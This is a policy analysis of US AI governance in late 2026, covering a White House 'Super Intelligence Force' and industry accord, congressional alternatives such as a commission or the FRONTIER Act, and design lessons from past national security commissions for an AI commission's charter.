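Six executives signed the accord with Trump on 29 September: Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do and how they behave. Trump has called it "morally binding", but it seems to have no legal force. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised it that day as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them.

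The accord got its first dates on 3 December, when members of the task force met representatives of the companies. (Musk's business now appears on the list as SpaceX.) As CNA (2026) reports, the White House described the commitments in language of varying strength:

- **By 31 December 2026** the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They also agreed to announce a process for putting internal controls in place, for instance to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
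- **By 31 January 2027** they committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls.
- **By the same date** each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether the company is complying with the accord.

The last two dates are poorly coordinated. A board committee that meets in mid-January could review compliance before the company has finished writing its standards, and the auditor may have been working for only a few weeks. The first reviews will probably show that the teams and procedures exist but reveal little about how well they work. The task force will then have twelve days before its own report is due.

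The White House statement, as CNA reports it, doesn't specify who sees the results. The companies promised to announce their process for internal controls, so the public should hear about that. The board committee will presumably see the auditor's findings, but the statement doesn't require a company to publish them or send them to the government. Clayton and Cairncross's working group can ask for them, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House would probably agree. But because the company hires the auditor, who reports to its board, outsiders have little to check.

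SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, but it is stronger on this point because it requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. For companies that meet California's thresholds, the accord adds an auditor and a board review to the existing disclosure requirements. That would be a real gain if people outside the company could read the results.

### Four proposals for Congress

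Critics of the force mostly object that it isn't a law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only good publicity. The table lists the main alternatives. For the two committees, it shows the usual powers and lifetimes, because the actual ones would depend on the resolution that created each committee.

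| Proposal | Who must agree | Powers | Lifetime | Who gets the findings | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan commission | Both houses and the president | Advice | First report in six months; no end date proposed | Congress | Study delays action |
| Joint select committee | Both houses | Hearings, and subpoenas if the resolution allows | Usually no longer than one Congress | Both houses | Takes work from existing committees |
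| House select panel | The House | The same | The same | The House | The same |
| FRONTIER Act | Both houses and the president | Binding duties on AI companies | Until Congress changes the law | Federal officials | Trump rejects new regulation |

#### A bipartisan commission

On 23 October, Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the secretary of commerce, argued for a commission in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). She wants its members to include congressional committee leaders, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and of business, including AI developers. The commission would answer four questions: what the federal government should be able to do, what developers and users of AI are responsible for and how to enforce it, how information about risks should reach regulators, and which international agreements are most urgent,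 including with China. She doesn't say whether the commission should have subpoena power or when it should close.

Baird partly answers the complaint about delay by proposing that Congress require embedded independent reviewers and a government safety review right away, while the commission works on the rest. She also proposes a short deadline, citing a task force that the Markle Foundation set up in April 2002, when she was its chief executive. Within six months the task force had a plan for sharing intelligence among agencies, and the 9/11 Commission later took up much of that plan.

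That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Markle task force was private. It didn't need a law, an appropriation or congressional leaders to choose its members. The 9/11 Commission took almost twenty months to report, and the Congressional Research Service allows six months or more for setting up a commission. If the new Congress passed a law in January 2027 and the six-month deadline for the initial report ran from the first meeting, the report would arrive around January 2028, well after the spring of 2027, when Baird hopes Congress will be ready to act. If the deadline ran from enactment, it could pass before the members had met. Her article also doesn't mention that Congress has already had one temporary commission on AI, from 2018 to 2021.

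A better argument for a commission is that it could win votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. To override Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Those Republicans might find it easier to support the unanimous report of a bipartisan commission than a Democratic bill. But a legislator who would rather not vote on AI at all can cite the commission as a reason to wait. Trump would also have to sign the law creating the commission, or Congress would have to find the votes to override him before the commission had begun its work.

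#### A select committee

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank where Baird is a senior fellow, has proposed a joint select committee of Congress. Its *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) focuses mainly on automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and argues that the threat is urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

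Congressional leaders can appoint a select committee in days, and its members are sitting legislators who can vote on their own conclusions. If Congress creates a joint committee by concurrent resolution, both houses must approve it, but the president doesn't have to sign. The House can set up its own select panel by simple majority, which makes this the only one of the four proposals that neither the Senate nor the president can stop.

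Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, declined as recently as October to rule out a select panel on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he supports one.

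The same resistance defeated the 9/11 Commission's advice on homeland security and the Solarium commission's on cyber committees. It is partly selfish, but AI also touches defence, commerce, intelligence, labour and the courts, and the existing committees have staff who know those subjects. A House panel that could hold hearings but not write bills would take less power from those committees. Jeffries might get such a panel approved more easily, but it would have to hand its findings to the committees that hadn't wanted it.

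More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to quickly assess the causes of AI incidents and report to Congress. A caucus can start work without a vote, but it can't issue subpoenas, so it will depend on what those contacts choose to share.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would regulate AI developers directly. Trahan has been reworking it. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. The Center for American Progress worries about much the same danger, but the bill would put duties on companies without further study.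 It would also override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so states could keep or pass tougher rules.

Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She could then no longer present the bill as bipartisan, and she will need support from both parties in the Senate. Supporters of early legislation can point out that incident reporting doesn't depend on settling how dangerous AI is, and that the reports would give any later commission better evidence. A sceptic might answer that Congress could write the wrong definitions into law, and a threshold based on computing power may turn out to be one of them.

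A bill like this also has to specify which official receives the reports. If the final text creates an under secretary for AI security, as supporters of a new federal office would like, that post would remain after a commission closes, so later findings on AI would still have a designated recipient. The post would have to be filled, however, and the White House post on weapons of mass destruction was not filled under Bush.

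### What changes in January 2027

The change of majority has no direct legal effect on the Super Intelligence Force, because Trump created it, it reports to him, and he remains president. But every bill that hasn't passed by 3 January, including H.R. 9925, expires with the old Congress. Trahan will have to reintroduce it under a new number, and committees will have to start over. This may be a smaller setback than it sounds, since her party will run those committees and she can begin with the version she prefers. The yearly defence bill is the best remaining chance to legislate before the new Congress, but the AI provisions that legislators were trying to add to it in November concerned chip exports to China.

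The new majority will be able to request the force's report. House and Senate committees can call its leaders as witnesses and issue subpoenas if necessary. Democrats have said they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The White House could withhold the report as confidential advice to the president. Tom Ridge declined to testify on similar grounds when he ran the White House homeland security office. Clayton and his three vice chairmen have weaker grounds for refusing to testify, because they also head agencies or hold Senate-confirmed posts, and committees routinely question such officials. They might still refuse to discuss what they told Trump.

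Whether anyone acts on the report will depend partly on what the force recommends about incident reporting. Michael can set up a voluntary system on Trump's authority, but only Congress can make reporting mandatory nationwide. Clayton has said the force will consider what Congress could do. If the force recommends mandatory reporting, Trahan could cite the president's own task force in support of her bill, provided the White House gives her access to the report.

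## Which design choices kept findings in use

The table compares the main cases on mandate, publication, addressee and follow-up.

| Body | Mandate | Publication | Addressee | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMP Commission, last round | Too short; two-thirds gone before the first meeting | Detailed, but 10 to 18 months late | Nobody with power over the civilian grid | The responsible department's own status report |
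| Hart-Rudman Commission | Enough, with six months left over | Early, with a detailed plan | Defense secretary, who controlled little of it | None until the September 11 attacks |
| 9/11 Commission | Enough after an extension; one month left over | Best-selling report; many files still closed | President and Congress, under public pressure | Private report cards |
| Graham-Talent commission | Enough, plus an extra year | Clear, but tied to a forecast that failed | White House post that Bush left empty | Its own report card, then private bodies |
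| Cyberspace Solarium Commission | Enough after an extension | Report and draft laws | Congress, with legislators on the commission | Yearly count, mostly private |
| AI commission (NSCAI) | Enough after an extension; seven months left over | Quarterly advice, draft laws, final report | Defence committees that had asked for it | No count |
| Transport safety board (NTSB) | Standing | Free database | Secretary must answer in 90 days | Staff track each recommendation until it closes |
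| Nuclear safety board (DNFSB) | Standing, but down to one member | Public recommendations | Secretary must answer in 45 days | Weak since the board lost its quorum |
| California working group | Enough | Draft, then final report | Governor who had asked for it | Yearly state reviews from 2027, though not of the report itself |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No end date; members' terms end in 2029 | Yearly report and short briefs | General Assembly, with no duty to answer | Possible review from September 2027 |
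| Super Intelligence Force | 120 days to report; no known end date | No known duty to publish | The president | None known |

Findings stayed in use where an office with the power to act already wanted them, and where some organisation kept working on them after the commission closed. The Solarium Commission had both, and Congress kept enacting its proposals for several years. The EMP Commission had campaigners, but no office with power over the grid was willing to act on its findings.

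Extra time helped less than one might expect. A short mandate can ruin a report, but the Graham-Talent commission had a year to promote its advice and still couldn't get its bill through Congress. The AI commission, by contrast, got some of its text into law before it finished its final report.

### Crises, majorities and disputed findings

Most differences between the rows have more than one explanation. The September 11 attacks revived the Hart-Rudman plan and created the audience for the 9/11 Commission. A new majority in Congress passed the second 9/11 law, and a new president undid some of the Solarium commission's gains. The quality of the findings also matters. Engineers dispute the EMP Commission's field-strength figures, and the Graham-Talent forecast did not come true. Officials who ignored either commission may have been negligent, or they may have read its report carefully and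 disagreed.

Comparing recommendations from the same commission avoids some of these problems. The 9/11 Commission's advice on the intelligence agencies and on congressional committees came from the same ten people, after the same attack, in the same best-selling book. Congress enacted much of the advice on the agencies but ignored the advice on its committees. It also created the cyber director that the Solarium commission recommended, but not the select committees. In both cases, the advice failed where Congress would have had to give up some of its own power. This is the best-supported lesson in the table, but it is hard to apply when drafting a charter, because a charter cannot make legislators willing to lose a committee.

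The evidence that follow-up kept findings in use is weaker. The same law created the Solarium and AI commissions, and only the Solarium commission had successors who kept a yearly count of the recommendations carried out. But nobody scored the AI commission's recommendations, so the two commissions' implementation rates can't be compared.

### Tama's 51 commissions

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, studied all 51 US national security commissions that reported from 1981 through 2006. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, he defines a commission as a temporary advisory panel with at least one private citizen and a deadline of four years or less. He leaves out the base-closure commissions because their lists had legal force.

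*Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012) describes and criticises his two measures of influence. The first was whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. For the second, he interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials and asked for ratings of each commission's effect on policy, from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The median commission scored 2.95. Scores ranged from 1.33, for a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces, to 4.61, for the 9/11 Commission.

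Tama found that commissions had more influence if they followed a disaster or scandal, if the executive branch created them, and if their task was narrow. A crisis makes the status quo unpopular only for a while, so it matters that Congress is slow to appoint members. A narrow task makes agreement easier. He thinks commissions persuade mainly through political credibility, because legislators see a proposal as safe to support when respected members of both parties endorse it unanimously. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), Tama reports that more than two-thirds of the panels he studied were unanimous.

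Tama's best example is the Robb-Silberman Commission, which President Bush created in 2004 after inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Bush created it mostly to relieve political pressure. But when the commission made 74 proposals in March 2005, he ordered agency heads to say how they would carry out each one, and his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, kept meeting with officials who resisted. The FBI's director opposed putting his intelligence and counterterrorism divisions into a single service under the budget authority of the new director of national intelligence. Within a year the FBI had a national security branch along those lines. Officials told Tama that this and a similar change at the Justice Department would not have happened without the report.

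The scores warrant caution. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, pointed out that a 2000 commission on terrorism scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the next year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored 2.78, although Johnson, who worked for it and so isn't neutral, credits it with several quiet improvements. Tama had between two and twenty ratings per commission, with a median of six. If two of six raters had each scored a commission one point higher, its average would have risen by 0.33, which is more than the gap between those two commissions.

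Tama replied that officials' ratings take account of changes that outsiders can't see. That is a fair defence of the ratings, but neither measure shows whether findings stayed in use, because a reform that a later president reversed would still count as adopted. The two-year window includes the Homeland Security Act, enacted about two months before the Hart-Rudman report's window closed, but excludes the second 9/11 law, enacted three years after its report.

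The finding about executive commissions may also partly reflect which subjects presidents choose. A president can set up a panel on a change he is already willing to make, whereas Congress often sets one up because the president isn't interested. Tama's tests control for other variables, but 51 cases are too few to control for many.

*U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama 2013) extended the data to January 2009, well before the Solarium and AI commissions. Congress created both commissions without a recent disaster and gave them broad tasks, so Tama's three conditions would predict little influence. Both still got text into the annual defence law, probably partly because they had draft language ready.

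### Zegart's count of ignored advice

Amy Zegart, another political scientist, was much more critical. She analysed every presidential commission from a 20-year period and called them "almost worthless in terms of policy impact" but politically very useful, according to KPBS's *Once A Critic, Obama Now Embraces Commissions* (2010). She said a president has too little time for every problem, and a commission lets him promise to come back to one later.

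Zegart (2007) tracked 340 recommendations that unclassified studies made between 1991 and 2001 for improving the intelligence agencies. By the September 11 attacks, 268 of them (79 percent) had led to no action, and the government had fully carried out only 35.

Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007) lists the twelve studies behind the count, and only six were commissions. The others came from think tanks, the FBI, a House committee's staff and a White House review. Her table's figures add up to 97 recommendations from commissions out of 340, or 29 percent. The total of 268 doesn't show whether the commissions' advice did better or worse than the rest.

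Her cut-off date also gave the later studies little time to have an effect, since the Hart-Rudman Commission's last report was less than eight months old when the attacks came, but most of the recommendations that led to nothing were at least three years old by then. The five studies that reported from 1999 onwards made only 59 of the recommendations. Even if all 59 led to nothing, at least 209 of the 281 older ones (74 percent) did too.

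Tama attributes the disagreement to Zegart requiring full implementation while he counted adoption, and to her studying a decade without a major intelligence crisis. Both explanations seem right. An older study by Thomas Wolanin, which Tama cites, had a result between theirs. It traced 99 commissions and found that the government had acted on an important recommendation from roughly half.

*Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves, 2017) tested one possible source of a commission's influence, its standing with the public. Four survey experiments compared reactions to a president who acted alone with reactions to one who used a commission. Approval didn't differ significantly, and people didn't expect a commission's policy to work better. These results suggest that an AI commission can't count on its form alone to win over voters, but they don't refute Tama,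 whose argument is partly about legislators and officials.

### Seven clauses for an AI commission

These clauses are written for a commission that Congress creates by statute. The statute protects the commission from a president who wants to abolish it, but judging by Tama's evidence, it may also make the commission somewhat slower and less influential.

#### A clock that starts with members and money

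The charter would give the commission six months, starting once a majority of members have been appointed and cleared and the first money is in its account. This is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened to the EMP Commission, which lost most of its last mandate before it met. A commission on manufactured housing, cited by the Congressional Research Service, is a partial precedent because its members had to be appointed within 60 days "after funds are provided".

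Congress would give up a predictable delivery date and might miss that year's defence bill. The clause also makes one form of obstruction easier, because an official can keep the clock from starting by withholding the money. Congress should therefore appropriate the money in the same law and let the members already appointed begin unclassified work after 90 days. Commissions can also cause delays themselves, as in 2010, when, according to the Hoover Institution, a majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission refused to comply with its statutory reporting deadline.

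#### An unclassified report and a 30-day review

Agencies would have 30 days to mark particular passages in the public report, with a reason for each and a senior official's signature. On day 31 the commission would publish everything they had not marked. Three of the EMP Commission's unclassified reports spent 11 months at the Defense Department, which had no such deadline.

A rushed reviewer might miss something dangerous, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, so the commission would need its own technical check before submitting the text. An agency could evade the clause by marking whole chapters for removal, and the commission could evade it by moving awkward findings into a classified annex. Requiring the report to state how many pages each agency removed, and how many are in the annex, would at least make this visible.

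#### An addressee named by function, with a successor

The EMP Commission's charter was written before the Department of Homeland Security existed, and President Bush never filled the White House post meant to receive the Graham-Talent commission's advice. The charter for an AI commission should therefore direct its findings to "the official who coordinates federal policy on AI", require the president to name that person within 30 days of any vacancy or reorganisation, and name a fallback recipient, such as the director of the White House budget office.

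Even an official who wants to carry out a commission's recommendations may not stay long. *Implementing Change* (Zegart 2011) gives a median tenure of 3.3 years for Senate-confirmed cabinet secretaries and an average of less than a year and a half for directors of national intelligence up to then. An official who receives a five-year plan will probably leave before it is finished, so the duty to carry it out has to be assigned to the office.

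The drawback is vagueness, because two officials can each say the function belongs to the other. A president could also name a junior official with no staff or budget. Congress could require a Senate-confirmed addressee, but the fallback would also have to work when that official's post is vacant.

#### A duty to respond

The addressee would publicly accept or reject each recommendation within 90 days, give reasons, and publish dates for carrying out the ones it accepted. This requirement is modeled on the transport board's rules. As the Robb-Silberman case shows, a president can get the same result without a statute, but only while he wants it.

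The replies would take staff time, and lawyers would probably make them cautious. A commission might also start writing small recommendations that are easy to accept. The obvious way to evade the clause is to accept a proposal "in principle", so it should treat any acceptance without a date and a responsible official as a rejection.

San Francisco's voters gave stronger powers to a temporary task force created to streamline the city's boards and commissions. For bodies that rest on ordinary city law, the task force can introduce ordinances that take effect within 90 days unless eight of the eleven supervisors reject them, according to San Francisco's Commission Streamlining Task Force (2025). For bodies in the city charter, which only voters can amend, the supervisors merely had to hold a hearing on the proposed changes by 1 April 2026 and decide by July whether to put them on the ballot.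 Congress is unlikely to let an AI commission introduce measures that take effect unless legislators reject them, for the same reasons that make base closure a poor model. Requiring a hearing by a set date is more realistic, although either house can change its own rules to avoid the deadline.

#### Records and data

Besides interview notes, an AI commission's archive should include test results, the exact version of each model, the instructions testers gave it and the code that scored the answers. Without these, a later reader can't tell whether a finding has become outdated or was wrong from the start. The charter should also specify which branch of government owns the files and when they open, since the 9/11 Commission's request that its files be opened in 2009 had no legal force.

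The archive would attract thieves, and companies might share less if they knew their material would go into it. Companies could also lend data on condition that the commission return it, which would leave the archive with the conclusions but not the evidence. The commission should therefore publish a list of the data it had to return.

#### A funded year after the report

Keeping a commission's staff for a year after its report covers one full cycle of the defence bill. The Graham-Talent and biotechnology commissions both had about a year, whereas the 9/11 Commission had a month. The commissions Tama studied cost an average of $3 million each, so a small staff for another year would be cheap by federal standards. Tama also found that promoting the report helps. Harold Brown, who led the Aspin-Brown Commission after Aspin's death, told him that he had not done this: "We didn't make a big push."

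Members of a commission extended for a year might spend that time on publicity or on lobbying for another extension. The charter could limit the staff to briefing officials, drafting text and judging the replies to the commission's recommendations. Congress could still defeat the extension by authorising it but never appropriating the money.

#### A named body to revise the findings

A standing office would mark each finding as current, outdated or uncertain every six months and give its reasons. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has already updated its own AI guidance, could do this for technical findings. Nobody did it for the AI commission's report after October 2021. The House Intelligence Committee did review the 9/11 Commission's findings this way, but only after 22 years. It assessed how well the reforms had worked and where gaps remained now that threats had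 changed.

An office that can revise findings could also weaken them, and a busy one could mark everything "current". The original wording should stay online beside each revision, and staff who disagree should be able to publish a dissent. Revision also has to cover reforms the government has already adopted. In a separate essay for Hoover, Zegart wrote that some intelligence reforms had failed and others had been counterproductive, adding red tape and fatigue.

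### What a 24-month delay would do to a six-month commission

Suppose Congress gave an AI commission six months, and it had the same delays as the EMP Commission, about 13 months before the first meeting and 11 months in review. If the six months began at enactment, the mandate would end about seven months before the first meeting. If they began at the first meeting, the commission would finish its report about 19 months after enactment, and the report would become public about 30 months after enactment.

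One way to estimate how far AI would advance in that time is to track its time horizon, the length of the tasks a system completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at roughly four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80 percent success. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from METR, the research group that developed the measure, gives 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

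If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a delay of *t* months multiplies it by 2 to the power *t/d*. With a doubling time of four months, an 11-month delay multiplies it by 2 to the power 2.75, or about 6.7.

| Delay | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (a 30-day review) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 11 months in review | 12.7 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 13 months before the first meeting | 20.2 | 9.5 | 3.6 |

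At the middle rate, if systems could do eight-hour tasks when a commission finished writing, they would be able to do tasks of about 54 hours by the time it published. With a 30-day review, that figure would be between nine and ten hours.

These numbers are rougher than they look. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. The best systems have reached that limit, so the current tests can't confirm that the trend has continued. A horizon 6.7 times as long also does not make a system 6.7 times as dangerous.

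The delay would also affect some findings much more than others. If the commission found that no federal office receives reports of AI incidents, that would probably still be true 11 months later. If it found that current systems can't break into a well-defended network without human help, a reader would have to check again. Waiting for a first meeting postpones the advice but doesn't make the evidence stale, since the commission hasn't gathered it yet. During security review, evidence the commission has already gathered goes out of date, so the review deadline is the more urgent clause for AI.

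### The case for letting findings expire

A time limit lets a commission's members be blunt, because they have no budget or career inside it to protect. James Baker, who co-chaired the Iraq Study Group, told Tama that "has-beens" are useful on commissions because they have "no political ax to grind". A closing date also forces people to finish. It gives companies less time to befriend the staff, although this helps little if many of the members already come from the industry, as with the AI commission.

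The strongest argument against a standing body is that it can prolong mistakes, because it tends to defend the advice it was created to carry out and can be hard for a government to get rid of. Agencies are "notoriously hard to kill", as Zegart puts it, because some interest group or politician will always resist, and governments usually respond to a failure by creating another agency. San Francisco's task force, which was meant to deal with the same problem, recommended moving most city commissions out of the charter and into ordinary law so that the city could adapt them more easily as circumstances change, according to SPUR (2026), a local policy group.

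A commission's advice can do harm after the commission has disbanded. Victoria's target for planned burning is one example, and the AI commission's idea of labelling each system with a single narrow task could have become another. If such recommendations lapsed, nobody would have to argue for dropping them.

A recommendation can expire while the duty to reconsider it remains. Suppose a commission recommends special rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Its charter could make the recommendation expire after two years unless the receiving office renews it, and require the office to publish its decision to renew, change or drop it, with reasons. The threshold would then not be permanent, but the office would have to keep reconsidering which models need special rules.

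Publishing any decision to drop a recommendation would also let voters judge that decision and help people tell a change of policy from neglect. The Solarium count doesn't separate the two.

A weakness of this arrangement is that an office with a hundred findings to reconsider will soon renew them routinely, without reconsidering each one. A commission should probably choose the ten or so findings that matter most and let the rest expire when it disbands.

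### Temporary, standing or paired bodies for AI

A temporary commission suits questions that need a political settlement, such as what powers the federal government should have over AI developers. It can bring in senior people for a few months, but it is badly suited to monitoring a technology that changes several times a year. Repeated commissions would not solve this, because "commission fatigue" may limit how many a Congress or a president can use, as Brookings' *Investigations Done Right and Wrong* (2016) warns.

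A standing body can collect incident reports, notice when a finding has gone out of date and press for replies. The UN panel could assess the Hugging Face incident within weeks because it already existed. But standing bodies can weaken while their charters stay the same. The nuclear safety board still has its statute but only one member. It would help to appoint members for staggered terms, let them stay until a successor arrives, and allow staff to publish incident data without a quorum.

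Pairing a commission with a standing office would give each the work it does best, with the commission making proposals and the office receiving and revising them. The evidence for this is thin but encouraging. The Robb-Silberman Commission reported just as the government was setting up the office of the director of national intelligence, and an official told Tama that the first director had modelled his "entire strategic plan" on the report. In Victoria, a temporary monitor checked the bushfire recommendations before a permanent inspector-general took over oversight of emergency services. The biotechnology commission, however, designed an office to inherit its work, and Congress had not created it by the end of 2025.

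The standing body should therefore exist before the commission reports, even if it is only a small unit inside an agency that Congress already funds. Pairing it with a commission costs more, and the two may compete. An agency could use the commission as an excuse to wait, so the law should require it to start collecting incident reports at once. The commission could review the agency's performance, since a standing body is a poor judge of its own record.

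If Congress will pay for only a standing office or a temporary commission, the office looks like the better choice for AI. It would be slower to propose anything bold and easier for companies to win over. But it could tell Congress within months if its advice had become wrong, which the earlier AI commission could not do. The choice is less clear for legislators who expect the president to leave the office's leadership vacant, because a commission appointed by congressional leaders could at least finish one report.
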